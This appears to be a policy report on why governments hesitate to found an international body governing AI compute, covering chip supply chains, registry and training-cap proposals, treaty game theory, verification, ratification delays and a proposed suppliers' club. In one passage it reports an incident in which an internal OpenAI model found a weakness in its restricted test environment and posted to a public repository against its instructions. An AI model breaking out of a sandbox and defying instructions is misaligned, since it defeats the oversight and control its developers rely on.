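# Founding membership and incentives to join international bodies governing AI compute

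## What a body governing AI compute would do, and what it means to found one

Compute is the computing power, supplied mainly by advanced chips in data centres, that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. Since 2023, researchers have proposed an international body to govern it. Depending on the proposal, the body would keep a record of large chip holdings, license their use, send inspectors or set limits. Several proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material.

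As of early December 2026, no international body governing AI compute exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found in April that the international proposals were still concepts or in early negotiation, and no government has announced a compute body since. The groupings that made news in 2026 do other work. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) coordinates policy, and 29 states signed its agreement as founding members in July, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain coalition, agreed in November on five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

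### Why compute attracts proposals

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make chips easier to govern. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, usually in one place with matching power and cooling, so outsiders can find the site. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. Finally, very few companies can make them.

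Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw. A cluster of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a small building. A cluster a tenth as big can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier they cite detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below.

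Ownership records cover more AI chips than satellite imagery does. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, although Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips. They expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A body set up today could therefore track large clusters fairly well but would know much less about small ones. That gap will matter more over time, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer chips.

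### The supply chain and the states that hold it

The small number of manufacturers also determines which governments would bring leverage to a founding conference. Firms such as Nvidia design the chips, and a foundry prints the circuits on silicon wafers using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A packaging plant then joins the logic chips to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centres and rent out time on them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiles the leading market shares at each step for 2025.

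| Stage | Leading share | Where the leading firms are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | Mainly the United States |
| AI chip design | 86% (Nvidia) | United States |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea |
| Chipmaking equipment | 70% (five firms) | United States, Netherlands, Japan |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | Netherlands |
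| Leading-edge fabrication | 92% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Nearly 100% (three firms) | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | Taiwan |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | United States |
| Primary gallium, a chip material | 99% | China |

Akimitsu also measures the concentration of these markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares and multiplies the sum by 10,000. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud services score 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography the maximum of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is a little over two for memory and barely more than one for packaging.

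The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan each have jurisdiction over something the others would struggle to replace, and China has the gallium, whose export to the United States it banned in 2024. Marciniak (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that control over such bottlenecks can give a state non-military power.

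A body governing AI compute might count chips at the packaging stage of the supply chain, where it would catch most AI hardware and little else. Epoch AI estimates that four US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Much of the remaining logic goes into phones, personal computers and networking equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), while high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging serve AI almost exclusively.

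### What the body might do

Proposals differ mainly in how much they would require of members, and a registry would require the least. In the version that Sastry and colleagues describe, chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a common ledger, which auditors could use to check for missing chips. Seven of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a record of where chips are.

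A body could go further and set common standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible organisation that would write safety norms for advanced AI and help governments apply them, and might later audit compliance and issue certificates or licences. Four of the eight proposals would have an authority approve large training runs in advance, and two would license developers or users.

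Inspections test whether declarations are true. Seven of the eight proposals would put inspectors on site, and several add tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, or reruns of the work a developer says it did.

The most restrictive function is setting caps. A cap might apply to chip production or, more often, to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train one model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap of 10^25 FLOP, which it calls a "Compute Pause Button". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. Two other proposals set the cap at 10^27, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. The EU's AI Act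 doesn't forbid training above 10^25 FLOP, but it presumes that models above that threshold pose systemic risk and attaches duties to them.

The draft treaty would also monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. That is about 600 times smaller than the clusters satellites can reliably detect, so the regime would depend on chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections, and therefore on cooperation from the states that host the chips. A stricter cap would make the body more dependent on these governments, which have the most to lose by joining.

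The technology is more developed for the lighter forms of governance. Cloud companies already keep billing records of each customer's chip-hours, and Ansari rates monitoring from these records as deployable now. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. A body that began with caps would therefore have to rely on human inspectors for years.

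Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that it is too early to consolidate AI governance in a central body. They think the technology moves too fast for one organisation to keep up, and that a network of overlapping forums can try several approaches and survive the failure of any one. This seems a better argument against a central body that writes safety rules than against a central registry, since overlapping registries would count some chips twice and miss others.

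### One proposal in detail: the International Compute Governance Consortium

In May 2024, Behrens, Janků and colleagues at the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, proposed one of the lighter designs in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*. Their International Compute Governance Consortium (ICGC) would develop standards for the responsible use and distribution of compute. The G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, would back the consortium and help found it. Membership would be open to every country, and the members would govern it together. They propose open membership because they consider a cohesive international response impossible without some major states outside the G7, above all China.

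The consortium's main instrument would be a Global Compute Registry. Anyone with a large computing cluster in a member state would have to report its location and capacity, along with any change of ownership, especially if part of it went to a non-member. Owners would also have to verify the identity of customers they gave access to and report the type of use, much as banks must verify their clients' identities. Each year the registry would publish figures on the world's compute and a projection of its growth.

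Alongside the registry, the consortium would run a Compute Resource Impact Assessment. It would set and regularly adjust the amount of compute above which training counts as high-risk. It would also study how compute is distributed among regions and sectors, and how chip factories and data centres affect the environment. The consortium would have no power to refuse anyone compute, but Behrens and colleagues see it as groundwork for a possible later organisation with that power.

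The proposal gives little detail on recruitment. It names two places to look for members: the series of AI safety summits that Britain began in 2023, and the G20, which includes China and India. It offers governments no chips, money or technical help for joining, and sets no penalty for staying out. Companies in member countries would have to disclose where their clusters are and who uses them, while companies elsewhere would disclose nothing. A government that stayed out could still read the annual report. Ho and colleagues had already listed incentives to participate among the main open problems for an AI governance organisation and suggested, more speculatively, that shared access to advanced AI might be one such incentive.

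G7 backing would also leave gaps at the start. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are not G7 members (the Netherlands is represented only indirectly, through the EU), and between them they host most leading-edge chip fabrication, most production of high-bandwidth memory and all production of EUV lithography machines. The United States is a member but has since moved away from the idea. Behrens and colleagues cited a 2023 US executive order on AI, which required owners of large computing clusters to report them, as a precedent for their registry. The US government revoked that order in January 2025. Ansari still takes it as evidence that such reporting is administratively workable, which is fair, but it is no longer evidence that the US government wants such reporting.

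### From negotiation to accession

States usually found an international organisation by treaty, which their diplomats negotiate and their governments then sign. Signing normally commits a state only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. By ratifying, the state formally consents to be bound by the treaty's obligations, after obtaining whatever approval domestic law requires, often a vote in parliament.

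The treaty enters into force, and begins to bind the states that have ratified it, once the conditions in its text are met. The usual condition is a fixed number of ratifications, but negotiators can also require ratification by particular states. The IAEA's statute, for instance, required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from a list of five named powers. Lawyers call such a rule a minimum participation clause. A state that did not sign in time can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as signing and ratifying, but it must generally accept the text as it stands.

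A body governing AI compute could also be founded without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began with a G7 decision in 1989 and has no founding treaty. Ho and colleagues list it among the precedents for an AI governance organisation. A G7-backed consortium could start the same way. That would be quicker, since no parliament would need to ratify it, but its members would have no treaty obligations to it.

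In many organisations, founders and later members have the same rights on paper, but founders have the advantage of having written the rules. In a compute body, founders would gain a great deal of influence just from choosing the size above which data centres must report. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. If founders chose the lower threshold, many more sites would have to report, including sites in countries that had no say in the decision.

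Founders sometimes also give themselves lasting privileges. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank gives each founding member 600 extra votes. Other treaties reserve council seats for certain members or let existing members decide whom to admit. Later entrants may also have to make concessions, as in the World Trade Organization, where a government that wants to join must negotiate its terms with existing members.

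### Who should start?

The two largest AI powers do not agree that anyone should found a body to govern AI compute. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in September that the United States sees no need for global controls, while China is not opposed to international oversight within the United Nations. Advocates of a compute body have given four answers to who should found it.

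One answer to who should found such a body is the states that supply the chips, because together they could withhold hardware from anyone who stayed out. Another is the United States and China, whose developers released about nine in ten of the frontier models that Akimitsu counts for 2025. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explored the two countries' prospects for checking each other's commitments. Some would have other governments begin without those two, so that neither could hold up the founding. The last answer is to admit every willing state from the first day and let membership grow, which is roughly what the ICGC would do.

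## Why governments hesitate to join first

All four routes require some government to commit itself before it knows who will follow. That government bears the burden of restraint at once, perhaps by slowing its own AI developers or admitting inspectors. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because the resulting safety reaches every country, including those that accept no limits.

No higher authority can make a sovereign state join a treaty or comply with it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore modelled treaties that last only if keeping them is in their members' own interests. Barrett explained in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that a state can decline to negotiate, sign or ratify a treaty, and that a state that has ratified one can still violate it, since enforcement between states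 is often weak. Barrett wrote about fisheries, the ozone layer and the climate, but the same reasoning applies to compute wherever one state's restraint makes all states safer.

### A model with ten states

Suppose N states are deciding whether to join a treaty. Each state that joins loses c by restraining itself, and its restraint gives a benefit b to every state, including itself and those outside the treaty. If b < c < Nb, no state would restrain itself for its own sake, but the world as a whole gains whenever one does. With n members, each member ends up with nb − c and each outsider with nb.

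The table works this out for ten states, with b = 2 and c = 5.

| Members | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 135 |
| 10 | 15 | (none) | 150 |

Suppose ten states are deciding whether to join, and each one that joins gives all ten a benefit of 2 but gives up 5 itself. A state that joins alone loses 3, while the other nine gain 2 each for doing nothing. Joining leaves a government 3 worse off however many others have joined, so every government does best to stay out. All ten then get nothing, although each would have gained 15 if all had joined. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

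In climate policy, some states have tried to go first. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut their own emissions by that amount, but none of them did. Conditional offers did little better. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did the same, and it dropped the tax when they refused. At Kyoto in 1997, European officials offered a 15 per cent cut on similar terms and settled for 8 per cent.

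### Waiting until enough states have joined

A minimum participation clause removes the risk of contributing alone. Suppose the treaty binds nobody until three states have joined. Each of the three then gains 1. None of them wants to leave, because the treaty would lapse and the leaver would get nothing. No outsider wants to join either, because it gets 6 by staying out and would get only 3 as a fourth member. Researchers who study such treaties call this a stable coalition, a term that *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies to countries deciding whether to cooperate against infectious disease.

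The treaty needs at least three members to be worthwhile for them, since two would lose 1 point each. A group of three captures only 45 of the 150 points available. Each member gains 1 point while each outsider gains 6, so every government hopes that three others will join. A clause that requires three members before the treaty takes effect makes it safe to join, but doesn't make it attractive to be a founder.

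Negotiators could instead require all ten states to join. Each would then gain 15, and nobody could free-ride, since staying out would leave everyone with nothing. But a single holdout, whatever its reason, would block the treaty. The other nine would also be tempted to go ahead without it, since they would still gain 13 each. The holdout would then gain 18, so a government that expects its partners to give way has good reason to hold out, and then so does the next one. This stops only at three members, because losing another would make the treaty worthless to those left.

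A rule requiring everyone to join therefore works only if governments can bind themselves not to rewrite it. Barrett thinks they usually can't, because parties to treaties often renegotiate. If they can renegotiate and there are three or more players, full cooperation may be impossible. He adds that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when it would bring the largest gains. The same happens in the model. If b rises from 2 to 4, the value of full membership to the world rises from 150 points to 350, but two states are now enough for a treaty to benefit its members. The stable coalition shrinks from three states to two, and the share of the possible gain that it achieves falls from 30 to 20 per cent.

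Minimum participation clauses are nonetheless common. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) treats them as a response to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate. They help because a government can ratify without knowing this, since its duties begin only if enough others ratify too. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* reports that in laboratory experiments the rule worked very well when success required every player, but players often blocked smaller coalitions that would have been profitable for their members.

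The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Barrett judges that this requirement did little to change behaviour. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan said they would ratify only if they received generous credit for their forests. Barrett attributes the demand to their fear of losing industry to countries without emissions limits. The requirement probably gave them more bargaining power, because the treaty could no longer take effect without most of the remaining large emitters. It entered into force in 2005, but with weaker obligations.

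Barrett concludes from Kyoto that a treaty has to attract members, get them to comply and still require them to change what they do, and that trying to prevent free-riding on one of these requirements usually shifts it to another. Adding penalties, for example, may lead members to weaken the obligations so that no one is ever penalized. A compute treaty could fail the same way if its cap were set far above every member's current plans.

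### Benefits that only members receive

Founders could also change the payoffs by giving members something that outsiders cannot get, such as access to advanced chips. Call the value of this benefit s. A state that joins now gains b + s and gives up c, so it breaks even when s equals c − b, which is 3 in the example. If s is above 3, each state does better by joining, whatever the others do, so every state joins without waiting for the rest.

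The source of the benefit matters. If members had to fund it in cash, they would need to agree on who pays, and each would prefer that someone else did. Barrett found that compensating payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain. A benefit that the founders already control is more promising, provided they are willing to withhold it from outsiders, which may lose them sales. A trade penalty on outsiders would affect the decision to join in the same way, but it is similarly uncertain whether members would impose it.

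Outsiders may also find substitutes by making their own chips, smuggling chips in or renting computing time abroad. If they can replace a share x of the benefit s, joining is worth only s(1 − x) more than staying out, and that amount must still be at least 3. With s = 4, joining is worthwhile only if x is at most a quarter. The limit rises to half with s = 6 and three quarters with s = 12. Founders therefore need to know how much their chips are worth to other states today and how quickly those states could do without them.

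### What the model leaves out

The ten states in the model are identical, whereas a few real states hold most of the world's AI chips. A compute treaty that took effect after a set number of ratifications could start with three members that have hardly any compute between them. Negotiators could avoid this by naming states that must join before the treaty takes effect, or by requiring members to together hold a given share of world compute. Either rule gives the largest holders something close to a veto. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* finds that when states differ, requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but a state with enough bargaining power may secure a rule that lets it free-ride.

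Governments also care about their position relative to rivals. In the basic model, a member always ends up 5 points behind an outsider. If a government minded each point of a rival's lead as much as losing a point itself, the members-only benefit would have to reach 4, rather than 3, for joining to be worthwhile. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and expected this pressure to grow as AI improved.

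A third omission could change the nature of the problem. The model adds up each state's contribution to safety, so nine of the ten states provide nine tenths of the protection. But if a single outsider could build a system that harmed everyone, nine members might provide no protection. Suppose each state gains 20 if all ten restrain themselves and nothing if even one does not, while a state that restrains itself still loses 5. No state can then free-ride, because it gains nothing from the others' restraint unless it restrains itself too. A government will restrain itself if it thinks the chance that all nine others will do so is above one in four. If the nine decide independently and are equally likely to restrain themselves, it must think each one is about 86 per cent likely to do so.

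When a safeguard works only if every state takes part, governments may hesitate because they don't trust the others to join. A clause requiring every state to join before the treaty takes effect would help a great deal, because no state would have to contribute until then. Barrett warns against assuming that most international problems are of this easier type. AI probably combines it with the type in which each state's effort helps even if others stay out. Fewer unsafe projects would mean fewer chances of an accident, but one large accident might still be enough to harm everyone. The more a government fears an accident in one state outside the treaty, the less it will value a treaty among a few willing states.

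### Fear of undetected cheating

The analysis so far assumes that everyone can see which states restrain their training. If training can be hidden, a state could join, secretly keep training, and get the members-only benefit, s, without the loss of 3 that comes with restraint. Suppose members catch a cheat with probability p, and the only penalty is losing that benefit. A state then does at least as well by complying only if p times s is at least 3. With s = 4, members would have to catch at least three in four cheats.

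Barrett argued that a treaty able to stop states from staying out would also deter cheating without further measures, since the worst a cheating member can do is act as it would have outside the treaty. This holds if other members notice the cheating. With compute, they might not notice, and Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. Ho and colleagues add that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

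The best way to address this hesitation is to begin with duties that governments can check for themselves. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible form of verification, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally mechanisms built into the hardware. A government can do much of the first two without the consent of the state it is watching, by tracing shipments and payments and by looking for data centres in satellite and infrared images. For suspicious cases, Scholefield and colleagues point to the challenge inspections that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can carry out when a member suspects a violation.

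Rivals have accepted intrusive verification before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and they checked each other through notifications, technical monitoring and on-site inspections. Compute is harder to verify because a chip that inspectors have counted can still run a permitted job one day and a forbidden one the next, while a destroyed missile can't be used again. Countries could therefore verify a registry of large clusters with their own monitoring fairly soon, but a cap on training would need further verification.

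Negotiators who worry that strong verification will put states off joining will find only limited support in the record of environmental treaties. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* examined more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950 and found that provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on how many states ratified. More specific obligations had a small negative effect that was not statistically significant. But few environmental treaties require anything as sensitive as access to a military data centre. Negotiators may also have left out the provisions that would have put states off, in which case the existing treaties can't show how much those provisions would have reduced ratification.

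### How fines and detection affect joining

A body could try to offset weak detection with heavy fines. An informal model posted online in 2026 illustrates the difficulty with this, using a single AI developer that can join and follow the rules, join and cheat in secret, or stay out. The model compares six quantities, of which two are probabilities and the other four share one scale.

- Membership is worth 0.48 to the developer, and following the rules costs it 0.20.
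- Cheating brings an extra 0.35, but hiding the violation costs 0.10.
- A cheat has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a sanction, and an honest member has a 6 per cent chance of receiving one by mistake.

The fine must be large enough to make honesty better than cheating, but small enough that an honest developer still wants to join. A cheat's net gain is 0.45, which is the extra gain plus the saved cost of compliance, minus the cost of hiding. Dividing this by the difference between the two probabilities, 0.44, gives a minimum fine of about 1.02. An honest developer's surplus from membership is 0.28, and dividing this by the 6 per cent risk of a mistaken sanction gives a maximum of about 4.67.

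The model's baseline fine is 1.46, at which the margin for joining and the margin for following the rules are both 0.192. Halving the fine makes cheating worthwhile. Raising it by 50 per cent deters cheating more strongly but reduces the margin for joining to 0.149. By contrast, raising the chance of catching a cheat from 50 to 75 per cent increases the margin for following the rules to 0.557 without changing the margin for joining. It also lowers the minimum fine to about 0.65. Halving the rate of mistaken sanctions improves both margins.

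Heavier fines discourage honest members only because those members may be punished by mistake, so the trade-off would disappear if verification were perfectly accurate. If verification is so poor that honest members face more than about a 19 per cent chance of a sanction, no fine in this example satisfies both conditions. A compute body would therefore be wise to improve its verification before raising its fines.

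The same model also shows why early members are hard to find. It assumes that membership is worth nothing at zero coverage and becomes more valuable as the body covers more of the world's frontier AI capacity. With the fine at 1.46, joining is worthwhile only after verified coverage passes 36 per cent. The numbers are illustrative and the model treats one developer making one choice, so 36 per cent is not a forecast. Other values would still produce a threshold, as long as membership is worth little when few have joined.

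Fining states is harder than fining companies because someone has to collect the fine from a government. Under the penalty that Kyoto's negotiators agreed on in 2001, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in one period would have to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next. Barrett points out that the country could insist on a generous limit for the next period as a condition of taking part, and the penalty would then have no effect. The penalty also wasn't legally binding, because that required an amendment, which had not been adopted when he wrote in 2008. A compute body would do better to rely on penalties that other members can carry out themselves, such as stopping chip deliveries, or to have each government fine the companies in its own territory.

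### Exposure of secrets

Governments may also hesitate because verification would reveal sensitive information. To check a limit on training, inspectors might need to know where a cluster is, how large it is and what it is running. A rival could use the location and size to plan an attack, and details of what is running to copy valuable work. The problem is greatest for military sites, but exempting them would create an obvious place to cheat. Scholefield and colleagues want their proposed treaty to cover both civilian and military systems.

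Testing the models can require even more access. Some tests need only the answers an ordinary user would see, but deeper ones may need a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model and remove its safeguards.

Scholefield and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive work within each country. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would examine models developed in their own jurisdictions, using staff with security clearance. Members would recognise each other's results. Accredited private auditors could check a company's security and risk management, which should reveal less. The British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2024.

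Having national institutes test their own countries' models protects secrets, but each member would have to trust what another government's institute reported about that government's own companies. Such trust is easier between Britain and the United States, which are close allies and have long shared intelligence. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together performed similar functions. An American government would be unlikely to accept their assurances without an independent check, and a Chinese government would be just as unlikely to accept American ones. The most practical compromise may be for national institutes to test models and for outside monitors to measure the quantity of compute, which reveals much less than testing does.

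### Loss of sovereignty

A state that joins a compute body gives up some freedom to decide what happens in its own data centres. Barrett calls the right to choose whether to take part in a treaty one of the most important aspects of statehood. A state can usually withdraw after giving notice, which limits what it risks by joining but also makes its commitment less reliable for the other members.

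Governments may object most to decisions that the body has not yet made. Because algorithms keep improving, any compute threshold will need regular revision. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal to review the threshold at a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, and another to revise it as often as every couple of months. No parliament could approve each change at that speed, so ratifying the treaty would mean accepting limits that other people will set later.

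Founders can reduce this reluctance by leaving enforcement with national governments. In Scholefield and colleagues' own design, the network of national institutes would decide whether a model posed an unacceptable risk, but each state would be responsible for pausing development on its territory. They also describe a proposal for an international organisation that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its companies. Founders can also phase in duties, so that a government begins by reporting its large clusters and takes on inspections or limits only after seeing how the body uses the reports.

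The first binding international treaty on AI makes a concession of this sort by letting each party choose how to deal with private companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on compute. The Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three different choices. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises other appropriate measures.

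Such flexibility would be harder to offer in a compute treaty. Private companies own most of the clusters the body would want to monitor, and if each government could choose how to regulate them, companies might move their training to the most lenient member. Founders could still let governments choose how to enforce the rules, as long as the reporting threshold was the same for all.

### Disagreement about the risk

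Some governments would stay out even if they were sure that everyone else would join. In the ten-state model, a government that values each state's restraint at 0.4 instead of 2 would gain 4 if all ten joined but give up 5. That government is not free-riding, because joining would leave it worse off even with everyone else in the treaty. Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders, and says it may be unfair to force a state to contribute to protection it has no interest in. But an outsider's statements would not show whether it sincerely sees little risk or is pretending.

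Experts also disagree. Scholefield and colleagues found that supporters of an international agreement had proposed training thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. They also describe testing for dangerous capabilities as an immature science. A model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to cause the harm in practice. A sceptical government can therefore keep asking for better evidence.

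Joint scientific assessment is the usual answer to this hesitation, and it has come before agreement on climate change and biodiversity. Experts from 33 countries contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, and UN members committed in 2024 to creating a scientific panel on AI. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that the panel cover benefits as well as risks, so that more states have a reason to take part. They would also require companies to report incidents, since people may respond only to concrete harm.

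AI incidents have not yet convinced the United States that global controls are needed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its internal models had found a weakness in its restricted test environment and then posted to a public code repository against its instructions. Two months later, the US government still saw no need for such controls. A more serious incident might change its position, but a plan that depends on one would start only after the damage had occurred.

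Phased duties may be the better answer. A government that doubts the danger might still accept a registry that demands little of it, because the information would be useful if its doubts proved wrong. In the model, this lowers c, the burden of joining. A state that values each member's restraint at 0.4 would join a ten-member treaty with a burden of 3 if the treaty could not enter into force without it.

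### Slow ratification

Even governments that agree on a treaty's text take a long time to be bound by it. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a recent example. Nine states and the EU signed it on the opening day, 5 September 2024, including the United States and the United Kingdom. According to Eunews, the Council's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped that ratifications would follow quickly.

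After opening for signature, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence gained one more signatory in 2024, seven in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Albania's signature on 15 June brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The only ratification is the EU's, on 15 May 2026, more than 20 months after the opening. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 23 October, the Dutch government's treaty database still showed no other ratification and no date of entry into force.

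According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from members. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if the last ratification arrived in December 2026, the convention would not bind its parties until April 2027, about two years and seven months after it opened for signature.

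This delay is weak evidence of how quickly governments would join a compute treaty. They may see little urgency in a convention that largely restates values they already profess, and they might move faster to avert a danger that frightened them. But this convention requires no inspections and sets no limits on computing power, and a treaty that did would give parliaments far more to argue about.

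To save time, founders could begin with a framework convention, which sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report advice that the convention should list the intended protocols, set a timetable for negotiating them, and specify the means of verification. This matters because a framework can attract members by asking very little of them. When Barrett assessed the UN climate convention in 2008, almost every country was a party and all parties complied, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol was supposed to require those cuts, and its implementation period began 11 years after it was negotiated.

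Other researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review favor working without a treaty for now, through codes of conduct, technical standards and existing forums. A compute body could set up its registry this way, which is quicker, while parliaments considered anything binding. For later stages, it could adopt a rule like the one in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which lets members tighten existing controls through adjustments that need no new ratification. Members adjusted or amended the protocol seven times in its first 11 years.

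## Starting with the states that supply the chips

The states that supply advanced chips already control access to them and could reserve that access for members. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only five such states: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Three proposals from 2023 and 2024 would use control over chips to persuade other states to accept common rules, but no government has adopted any of them.

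### The case for a suppliers' club

The suppliers could begin without anyone else's consent, and five governments can agree faster than a hundred. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Belfield compares this concentration with trade in nuclear equipment. Each dual-use good on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which states coordinate their nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

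Outsiders would struggle to replace the chips they lost access to. The supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and Belfield notes that several near-monopolies still earn high margins although competitors have tried to enter. Buyers also have to keep buying, because new chips outperform old ones so quickly that a stockpile soon loses its value. Suppliers can therefore reward compliance year after year, whereas a single cash payment would lose its influence once paid.

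Members would also find it harder to cheat than oil producers, which can quietly sell extra barrels because they need nothing from the rest of their cartel. Taiwan cannot keep making the newest AI chips without Dutch lithography machines and American designs, so breaking the rules would put its own supplies at risk. This deterrent works only if the other members are willing to cut off a partner, which would also interrupt their own supply of chips.

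A suppliers' club could build on the US-led export controls on which the five already cooperate. Trade measures may also make treaties more effective. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) cites a study which found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. The provisions may not explain all of that success, since governments may accept trade penalties mainly where they already want a treaty to succeed.

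### Three designs compared

All three proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They differ in who would start and what an outsider would have to do.

| | Jurisdictional certification | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | A group of aligned states, or a wider group after a global summit | The United States and its democratic allies | The five chip-supplying states |
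| What an outsider must do | Regulate AI to a common standard, and perhaps restrict trade with uncertified states | Regulate frontier AI and help keep dangerous systems from non-members | Adopt a certified regime for frontier AI and track its advanced chips |
| What it gains | Access to members' markets for AI products, and possibly to their chips | Chips, AI systems and a share of the benefits | The right to buy advanced chips in quantity |
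| What it loses by refusing | Those markets, and possibly the chips | Chips, and possibly large-scale cloud computing and powerful models | New advanced chips in quantity |
| Who judges compliance | A new international organisation | The organisation's experts, other members and, informally, the most powerful members | An international agency, with the participating states controlling exports |

### Certifying whole countries

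Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies. In the version they sketch, a country would need to license three things:

- the training and release of models above a compute threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP
- the companies that train such models
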